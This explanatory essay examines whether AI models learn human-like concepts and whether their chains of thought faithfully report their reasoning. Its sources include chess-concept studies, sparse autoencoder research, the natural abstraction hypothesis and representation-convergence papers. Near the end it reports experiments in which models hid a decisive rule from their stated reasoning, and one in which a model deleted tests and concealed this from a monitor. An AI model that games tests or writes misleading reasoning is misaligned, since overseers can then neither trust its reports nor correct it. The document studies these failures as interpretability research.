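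A verbal explanation can be seriously misleading when a model uses a familiar word for a concept that differs from the human one. Readers get no warning of the difference, because a familiar word doesn't prompt them to ask what it means the way an unfamiliar one would. Suppose a model rejects a poem because it "is not a haiku", but the model's category excludes some poems that people would call haiku. The sentence may report the model's reason as well as any English sentence could, but a reader will draw the wrong conclusions about what the model would do with other poems.

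### A useful concept without a name

The best evidence that a machine can have useful concepts people lack comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its activations and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

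AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and compared it with inferior ones from the same search. They looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation on a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy such constraints, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero.

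This produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, the group trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

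One surviving concept combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, White can develop a bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose the direct move, but called AlphaZero's choice "clever" after studying the analysis.

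Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from practice. One concept, playing for space while behind in material, apparently did not transfer, since a player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but not in a later one.

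Even so, the study makes it plausible that people can learn at least some machine concepts from examples. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand from concepts that people are incapable of representing. The chess concepts are of the first kind, but the method could hardly have found the second kind, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn and then tested whether people could learn them too. They used puzzles because the players and the program had no common language for these ideas.

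AlphaZero does not write explanations, but the bishop move shows what could go wrong if it did. The nearest familiar reason, that the move develops the bishop, is true but would lead a reader to expect the direct move to e3. A longer explanation in ordinary chess terms, such as the one above, works much better for this position. So a faithful explanation is still possible without a word for the concept, but it is longer, which makes a short, inaccurate one more tempting. Some researchers try to shorten such explanations by coining words for a model's concepts.

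### A different way of dividing up the world

At the extreme, a system might use no human concepts at all. Wentworth (2024) discusses this possibility in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* while trying to identify the source of a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had described AI thinking as "utterly alien". Wentworth suspects that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners come to use the same summaries of the world, and gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being right.

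In the discussion below the post, Wentworth describes an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It simulates every particle in every person, but never reasons with concepts such as "person" or "company". To give it an instruction about a company, someone would have to specify the company in terms of quantum fields.

A commenter replied that such a capable system could itself translate its concepts into human ones. Physicists who know relativity can still answer a school mechanics question in the question's own terms, and the AI could work out what people would count as part of the company by predicting their answers. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answered that the AI would have no reason to adopt human concepts. It could simulate the effects of each sound its speaker might make and choose the sounds that would achieve its goal. In an exam, it could predict how the marker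 would behave without considering what the questions mean.

The commenter then asked why the difference would matter if the system always behaved as though it understood. Wentworth answered that its goals would still be in its own terms, so in unfamiliar situations, what it counted as a company could differ from what we mean by the word. Another participant added that predicting human approval works while there is a real person to predict. When nobody is present, the system needs a substitute for what a person would have said, and nothing in its training ensures that the substitute resembles a person's response. A critic disagreed, arguing that a model trained to predict text would get constant practice at extracting people's opinions from its simulation.

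The discussion so far concerns translating human concepts into the system's terms, but a faithful chain of thought requires translation in the other direction. The system could truthfully write that it simulated the particles in the room and read off the result. A physicist would understand that sentence, since people have the concept of a quantum field. But it would not help anyone predict the system's answer to a different question, and an account detailed enough to do so would be too long to read. If the system instead wrote an ordinary argument about motives and prices, readers could follow it easily, but it would describe a process that never took place. Fluent text would therefore be no evidence that the system thinks in human terms.

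Nobody in the exchange expects a real system to work like this, because it would take far too much computation. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* similarly notes that predicting a cannonball's path takes far less work with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. It predicts that a more capable system's concepts will be close to ours for everyday categories such as trees and tables, but will differ in theoretical physics, mathematics and specialised tasks.

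Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's post is milder than the earlier "utterly alien". Yudkowsky would not be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of electrons, but expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". A system that has no experience of effort might instead sort problems by which of several methods can solve them. If so, a chain of thought could be least reliable when it describes the reasoning itself, for instance by calling a step easy, even if its words for objects match ours.

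### Odd features and odd tools

Researchers have to measure a model's concepts to find these differences, and the results depend partly on the tools they use. The earlier finding that about 70% of features differ between two autoencoders comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired up the features of autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The 70% figure is for autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any other.

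Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to something unrelated. So a feature that is easy to interpret may still depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

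How closely sparse autoencoders agree on a model's features depends on their design and the amount of training data. Paulo and Belrose found that older designs agreed with each other more than newer ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency, reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features with suitable design choices. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference long before their features agreed with it.

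In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features returned in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group returned in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Different runs still placed their unstable features in roughly the same region of activation space, so the region seems to reflect something in the model even though the individual features do not. A strange feature that belongs to this group is therefore a poor candidate for a concept of the model's own.

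Autoencoders can also miss concepts that a model has. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, nearly all of them among the most common, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder may therefore never find a concept that a model uses rarely. On a real model, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a good score is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

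Researchers have to label examples to train a probe, so a probe cannot reveal a concept they do not already have. Freiesleben makes this point about a similar method. A feature would be better evidence of an unfamiliar concept if it appeared in independently trained autoencoders and changed the model's behaviour predictably when someone altered it. Researchers can also test whether the concept can be taught to another network, as Schut and colleagues did, because a quirk of the measuring tool should not help that network choose better moves in chess positions it has never seen.

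## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the evidence on it

The chess study tested individual concepts in a single program, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners in general, including humans. If the hypothesis is right, severe concept mismatch should be rare among capable systems. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims: abstractability, human compatibility and convergence.

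### Three claims

Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, the information that matters to distant parts of the world fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. An engineer predicting how a tank of gas will affect the machine around it needs the temperature, pressure and volume, but can ignore the individual molecules. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an exposition and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach it. It does need to track the cat's position and direction, which have more stable effects, and so would animals with different goals.

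Human compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many kinds of cognitive system learn and use roughly the same summaries. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a physical system might have a compact summary that nobody has thought of yet, so abstractability would hold for it but human compatibility would not.

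Wentworth classed abstractability and human compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader asked whether researchers could test convergence by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth said no, because the hypothesis is about internal structure, and two systems could behave identically even if their internal structures were very different.

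A follow-up simulation gave some support to abstractability. It compared two distant regions, of 110 variables each, in a randomly connected network where each variable depends linearly on others plus noise. The statistical relationship between the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the simulation could not test human compatibility.

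Science and language learning offer further support. Wentworth argues in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science could hardly work as it does unless compact summaries were often good enough. Babies also learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples cannot single out one meaning from all the possible ways of grouping things, so babies must already have a short list of candidates, much like the one adults have. This is better evidence about people than about machines, since people also have similar brains, so Chan, Lang and Jenner treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence that all minds converge.

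### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. The theorem concerns two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations.

A latent M mediates between the parts if they are independent given M:

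P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M).

Someone who knows M can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. A latent R is redundant if each part alone determines it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if any one patch is enough to work out the colour. A natural latent is both mediating and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is nearly a natural latent, because any sizeable region gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in another.

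The theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. To prove it when R takes separate values, fix M at some value m, and let p be the probability that R equals r. Because R can be read off either part, R equals r exactly when f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r. The parts are independent given m, so the probability of both is the product of the two:

p = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = p · p.

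Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so for each m, one value of R has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. R is therefore a function of M.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediating latent determines it. Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other and carry the same information, even if two systems encode it differently. OthelloGPT, for example, encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

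Few real cases meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share given M. Let ε_red be an upper limit on the uncertainty about R that remains after someone sees just one of the parts. Then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(R | M) is the uncertainty about R for someone who knows M. To see why, suppose this person now looks at X₁. At most ε_red of the uncertainty about R will remain, so the question is how much X₁ can remove. Some of what it reveals may be information that it shares with X₂, which is at most ε_med. The rest would be news even to someone who had already seen X₂, and that person has at most ε_red of uncertainty left to remove.

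### A coin flipped in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias M, which is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times (batch X₁), notes the median result R (in effect, which side came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times (batch X₂).

The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch nearly does, but an almost fair coin may land mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the next. The remaining uncertainty about R averages 0.058 bits.

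A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority side is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range contains 6% of the starting probability, and the uncertainty inside it is about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. It can be halved here, because only the second batch leaves any uncertainty about R. Now suppose somebody with no notion of bias explains the flips by the coin's shape and distribution of weight. If the two batches are independent given these properties, the properties must also determine, almost completely, which side comes up more often.

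The majority side is not a natural latent. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both favour heads, so someone who knows only the majority side can still learn about one batch from the other. The bias is a better candidate because, once it is known, neither batch gives any further information about the other, and both batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

### Translation between two agents

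Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The theorem already covers the case where Alice's latent is natural. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

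Because Bob can use X₁, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a system represents the concept its latent determines. A system could store the state of every molecule in one region of a gas and never compute a temperature. Its latent would determine the temperature, in that somebody could calculate the temperature from it, but nothing inside the system would need to correspond to temperature. Wentworth's imaginary AI could likewise satisfy the theorem without having a concept of a person or a company. The theorem also puts no limit on how hard the calculation is, so a translation may exist but be too difficult to use.

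Wentworth and Lorell expect real systems to represent natural latents, but this is an intuition they have not proved. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so it should suit a system that can pass only limited information between stages of processing. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the parts, so it should suit a system that has to handle unreliable individual inputs. Experiments such as ablation and patching are needed to determine whether a particular network computes with a natural latent.

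The theorem also does not match words to latents. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents could communicate using words for natural latents, but would still have to work out which word refers to which latent over which parts of the world. A network could represent temperature but use the word "temperature" for something slightly different.

Often no natural latent exists. An exact one requires that each part determine the value of some common quantity, and that the parts be independent given that quantity. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts and on the probabilities. They may not agree on the probabilities in domains where a machine predicts much better than people, as AlphaZero does in chess, and unfamiliar concepts seem most likely in those domains.

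### Goals, senses and knowledge

*Abstractions are not Natural* objects that systems share abstractions only because the systems themselves are alike. In its examples, a system with a colour camera may form a concept of blue, while one with a black-and-white camera will not, and an islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one.

Systems with different goals can form different concepts even when everything else is the same. For example, suppose two programs can each move a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels and flip them. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. Both must be short, so neither can contain a separate instruction for every pixel. The first would probably have categories for the top and bottom halves, and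 the second would probably have categories for the rim and the middle. If the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it risks being trivial.

Wentworth accepted part of this in a reply, agreeing that systems do have to interact with mostly the same environment. Their senses can differ, but the greater the difference, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Wentworth did not concede the point about goals and constraints, and said that if systems with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis, provided the goals rewarded general-purpose abilities and the systems had acquired them.

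The pixel game rewards a single narrow skill, so it does not meet this condition. The condition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a defender can describe almost any system that fails to converge as too narrow. But Wentworth also predicted that narrow systems would use some but not all of the natural abstractions in their environment, and that these abstractions would form a roughly discrete set.

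Discreteness means that no natural abstraction is extremely close to "tree" without being the same as "tree". Goals and experience affect which natural abstractions a system uses, but not which ones are available. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but no two people should have concepts of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's example of abstractions that are not discrete, one system might track a gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Since the weights can take any values, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts, each retaining slightly different information.

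A critic asked why concepts should not vary smoothly with small changes in a system's values, learning algorithm, training or senses. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that forms six clumps. One algorithm may find all six, while another groups them into three columns or two rows, but nobody would expect a smooth series of results in between. Different algorithms will still disagree slightly about which points belong to which clump. So even if Wentworth is right, two systems could have the same concept and disagree about borderline cases, which is enough to make a familiar word misleading.

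Differences between human cultures are a difficulty for the hypothesis, because people have nearly identical brains. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a journey by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding what a map drawn from above represented. Another commenter pointed to American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height, but changed after the aeroplane was invented. This suggests that the concept of ownership depends on what people want from it. Wentworth replied that the law was only a poor definition of a concept people already had.

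That reply works less well for a concept such as justice. One commenter argued that people can probably learn the concept "tree" by observing trees, but that "justice" depends partly on human social instincts, which are complex and owe much to accidents of evolution. If so, human compatibility may hold for physical objects but fail for many moral and social concepts. A language model could still learn the human concept of justice, but it would do so because its training text is full of people using the concept, not because the structure of the world favours that summary.

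The concepts people find natural may also depend on what they already know. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, which now seems a natural concept. A more capable system might find equally natural abstractions that people have not yet discovered. Human compatibility might then fail until people caught up, even if convergence held in the long run.

### Weak and strong versions

The commenter who raised the example of zero distinguished a useful abstraction hypothesis from a unique one. In the useful version, compact summaries work well, and a system that learns enough of them will probably learn ours. In the unique version, each phenomenon has a single natural description. Rival schools within a science are evidence against the unique version but not the useful one. If only the useful version is true, researchers still have to find out which of a model's abstractions, if any, correspond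 to human ones.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that mathematics based on redundant or conserved information describes those abstractions well. A theorem about redundant information does not show that any system learns it. They also complain that Wentworth had stated most of the definitions and proofs only informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a result, and they wrote formal proofs of several theorems. The 2025 paper partly answers this criticism by stating its assumptions and proving explicit error bounds, but it does not prove the universality hypothesis.

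Another gap is that nobody has specified which systems should converge. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which covers both brains and neural networks. They find the evidence from machine learning mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in a study of a mathematical task called group composition, networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

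Few people work on the hypothesis directly. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that they amount to one to ten full-time researchers. Much of the evidence comes from machine-learning groups that compare networks with one another or with people.

### Do different models converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind images and text. They suggested that when a model has to perform more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

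Their measure compares which items two models treat as similar. Suppose there are n photographs with captions. For each photograph i, an image model has a set A(i) of the k photographs with the most similar activations. A language model has a set B(i) of the k most similar captions. The score is the average overlap:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that the models agree on every neighbour, and a score of 0 means that they agree on none. The measure works even if the models have different numbers of dimensions or use different directions to represent the same things.

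Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on a range of visual tasks agreed more with each other than the weaker ones did. The researchers then compared image models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the image models. They also recognised that convergence is limited because different senses provide different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

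Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate such scores. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper model offers more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. If c is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

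S_cal = max((S − c) / (1 − c), 0).

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For another measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances.

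You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, disagreed about the overall arrangement. For each model, they built a spanning tree, the set of links that connects all 1,024 items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models shared. The overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. They then gave each shared link a weight of

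w = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ at 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for a little under 40% of its full value, and the models kept 35% of their original score on spanning trees. With τ at 0.01 they kept 5.5%. That is a severe standard, so the low figure alone proves little. It is more informative that as the standard became stricter, larger models lost much of their advantage over smaller ones.

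*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) asks whether 1,024 pictures are enough to measure agreement between image and language models. In a small collection, two models may agree on the neighbours of a car because there are few other cars. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable matches, but they count as disagreement. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1% of the collection. They also found that agreement no longer rises with ability among recent language models.

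Image and language models appear to agree about broad categories but to differ in how they arrange the items within them. Two models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept their agreement as the collection grew, so its size cannot fully explain why agreement between image and language models fell. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and under Wentworth's hypothesis, systems with different information may well use different abstractions. But when Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions, they still did not find fine-grained agreement.

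*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the dispute comes from tests of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but models that agree on neighbours can still disagree on other distances. When the number of neighbours is fixed, a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also calculate that about 88% of the links shared by two spanning trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. The spanning tree therefore mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours and adds little independent evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement.

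Shi and colleagues also find that the correction for model size can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among all layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Convergence on neighbours is better supported, at least at the coarse level that can be tested with a thousand pictures.

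*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between two models' representations does not settle what either model represents. For instance, two models might both group photographs of cows together, one because of the animals and the other because of the grass. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across images and text, but rejects the Platonic reading. It objects that Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation that models could converge to.

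### Translation without a dictionary

Text models provide a more demanding test. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model produces for a whole passage, and embeddings from different models are not directly comparable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating between them without needing any passage that both models have embedded. The method learns to map embeddings from two models, computed from different texts, into a common space.

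The translated embeddings had a high cosine similarity (they pointed in nearly the same direction) across pairs of models with different designs, sizes and training data. Someone who obtained only a database of embeddings could use the method to extract sensitive information about the original documents. The method can work only if the two models' arrangements of texts have enough structure in common for it to match corresponding regions.

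This is good evidence that text models converge, but weaker evidence that their shared structure comes from the world itself. All these models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have acquired the same structure from human language. The method also translates a model's summary of a whole passage, and the intermediate steps of different models' computations may have less in common.

### Do models agree with people?

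Testing whether a model's concepts are compatible with human ones requires a comparison with people's judgements. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a reverse dictionary task. The prompt contains a few descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B gave the exact intended word 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then measured the similarity between the activations that the model produced for descriptions of different concepts.

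The model's similarities between words had a rank correlation of 0.776 with people's ratings of how similar the words are in meaning, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictures of objects. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the older method and 33.3% for guessing. People do not always agree on this task, so even a perfect model of human concepts would score below 100%.

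Xu and colleagues also compared 67 language models. Those that did well on the reverse dictionary task arranged concepts similarly, while the weaker ones differed from each other. The closer a model's arrangement was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better it tended to perform on other tests of language and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.83). Huh and colleagues reported the same pattern for image models, and in these language models the shared arrangement also resembles the human one.

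Agreement is weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared such typicality ratings with the similarities inside language models. The models formed broad categories much as people do, but their similarities correlated at best modestly with the human ratings. Larger models did not reliably match the ratings better, and a model's design seemed to matter more than its size.

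*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested narrower categories in Italian. For each everyday concept, it took the examples that came to people's minds most and least readily and put each in a sentence stating that it is a type of the concept. It then measured which sentence a model predicted better. When people's preference between the two examples was slight, Llama-3.2-3B favored the more typical one 47% of the time, which is about chance. When the preference was strong, it did so 61% of the time. Larger models showed the same pattern. Rare words can make a sentence harder to predict whether or not the example is typical, so the test may understate how well the models capture typicality.

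The agreement on broad categories fits even a weak version of the hypothesis. The disagreement about typicality is harder to interpret, because two systems can agree about which animals are birds and still disagree about how typical each one is. A better test of discreteness would check whether a model and a group of people classify borderline cases the same way.

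## Whether shared concepts would make a chain of thought faithful

Language models seem to share many of people's broad categories but fewer of their finer ones. If a model thought entirely in human concepts, it could describe its reasoning in human words, but it might still not do so.

### An argument from short, correct answers

In 2024, eggsyntax asked on the forum LessWrong whether language models can reason about unfamiliar problems (*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*), and that November took the results of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that they can (*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*). A commenter on the second post suggested that reasoning models might be among the safest forms of advanced AI, because much of their computation happens in text that people can check. When eggsyntax objected that the text can be unfaithful, the commenter replied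 that reinforcement learning on final answers, with a penalty for long responses, should reduce the problem if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

The reasoning is that this kind of training pushes a model towards the abstractions that lead most efficiently from question to answer. If the hypothesis is true, any sufficiently intelligent system would reach these same abstractions, so such systems can interpret each other's reasoning. The commenter put a question mark after "humans" when listing the systems that have converged.

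The penalty could take the form of a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes later rewards worth less. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer after T tokens, then a chain that leads to a correct answer with probability p is worth

p · γ^T.

With γ = 0.999, a 400-token chain that always succeeds has an expected return of 0.67, and a 200-token chain that always succeeds has an expected return of 0.82. Training would favor the shorter chain even if it succeeded only 85% of the time.

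But T counts only written tokens, so the discount doesn't penalize computation inside a forward pass. A model can therefore also gain by moving work from the text into its activations, which makes the text more efficient but not necessarily the thinking. Contrary to the commenter, *o1 is a bad idea* argues that this kind of training makes models less interpretable, because it rewards any pattern that produces better answers. A length penalty should at least remove sentences that do nothing, since they reduce reward, but it gives the model no reason to add sentences that only readers need.

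The two sides also disagreed about the word "faithful". The commenter considered a chain faithful if it helps people predict the answer. eggsyntax pointed out that a biased model's arguments for (A) pass that test but fail Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. eggsyntax also doubted that models share our concepts, because evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that models do not consistently divide the world as people do. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the features depend heavily on the autoencoder. Despite these doubts, eggsyntax found it plausible that o1's chains were fairly faithful, but was not confident that this would last as models came to act more independently.

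### Five premises

To reach faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Natural abstractions exist in the domain, and people have them.
2. The model has learned them.
3. The model used them for this answer.
4. The model's words stand for them.
5. The model wrote down the ones that decided the answer.

The argument fails at its first step if a domain has no compact summary, has several equally good ones, or has one that nobody has discovered yet. The relevant evidence is either mathematical, such as the theorem on natural latents, or comes from comparing independently trained systems with each other and with people.

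A model can also fail to learn an abstraction that its data contain. Image classifiers that rely on textures learned to do so because textures predicted the labels well enough. Probes and comparisons with human judgements provide evidence about whether a model has learned an abstraction, but only in the domain they cover. Agreement between a model and a group of people about birds and furniture is little reason to expect agreement about chess endgames.

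A model may have a concept without using it every time. For example, a model with a feature for carrying in addition may output a memorized sum instead of calculating it. Only interventions on that run, such as ablation or patching, can establish which method it used. Pressure for efficiency does little to make the model use the concept, because a shortcut that works on the training questions may be more efficient than the natural abstraction.

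A model's words may not stand for its concepts in the way a reader assumes. It may apply a familiar word to a different range of cases than people do, or it may use a private notation. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) deliberately create such a notation. Because long chains take a lot of compute, they train a model to write a short sequence of tokens from a reserved vocabulary before it answers. These tokens had no meaning before training, so a reader cannot interpret them even if the concepts behind them are natural. Training for efficiency can therefore move a model away from human words, though ordinary models start with a natural-language prior that works against this. To test whether a model uses words as readers assume, researchers can check whether it applies a word to new cases as people do, and whether a paraphrase of the chain leads to the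 same answer.

Finally, a model may leave out the concept that decided its answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an experiment by Andy Arditi and others in which a model approved or denied loan applications and was rewarded for following simple rules, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model followed the rule but wrote irrelevant reasoning that didn't mention it, even though people have the concept "Canadian" and the model had a word for it. Researchers use hint tests to detect this kind of omission.

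The same post describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests for its code. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model stated its plan openly and briefly. When training also used a monitor to keep it from mentioning the cheating, the model wrote very long chains of thought in which it appeared to attempt the task. The concept of deleting a test was equally available in both versions, so the difference in the text came from what the training rewarded.

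The five premises together are not quite enough, because a faithful chain of thought must also describe correctly how each concept affected the answer. If the loan model approves an applicant for being Canadian, it could still write that the applicant is Canadian, that this makes no difference, and that a steady income justifies approval. That text includes the concept that decided the answer but misstates its role.

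The natural abstraction hypothesis supports only two of the five premises, that the concepts exist and that capable models learn them. The other three depend on the particular answer and on how developers trained the model. Even if each premise had a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones did, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

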